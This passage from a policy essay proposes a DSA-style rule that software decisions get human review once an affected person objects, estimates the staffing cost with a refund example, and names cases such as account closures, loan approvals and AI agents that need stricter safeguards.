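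One way around this problem is to follow the DSA, under which human involvement also begins only when someone complains. A general rule could extend this approach to other services. The software would make the decision, and if the person affected objected, someone with the power to change the result would have to read the objection. The rule would cover Ines's €25 refund without requiring the shop to read all 1,000 claims a month. If 5% of the buyers objected, an employee spending ten minutes on each objection would need just over eight hours a month.

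Such a rule would still be too weak for decisions that cause serious harm immediately, or that nobody has a reason to contest. Closing an account that provides someone's income needs human approval, approved loans need random checks to find those approved wrongly, and an AI agent needs limits before it starts. The general rule could apply wherever legislators have not yet written a stricter one. Clifford and colleagues envisage roughly this relationship between the GDPR and the platform work rules. Companies would object to the cost, with some justification for free services that receive millions of complaints. But a company that uses software to decide against its customers can probably afford to have someone read the replies of those who object.
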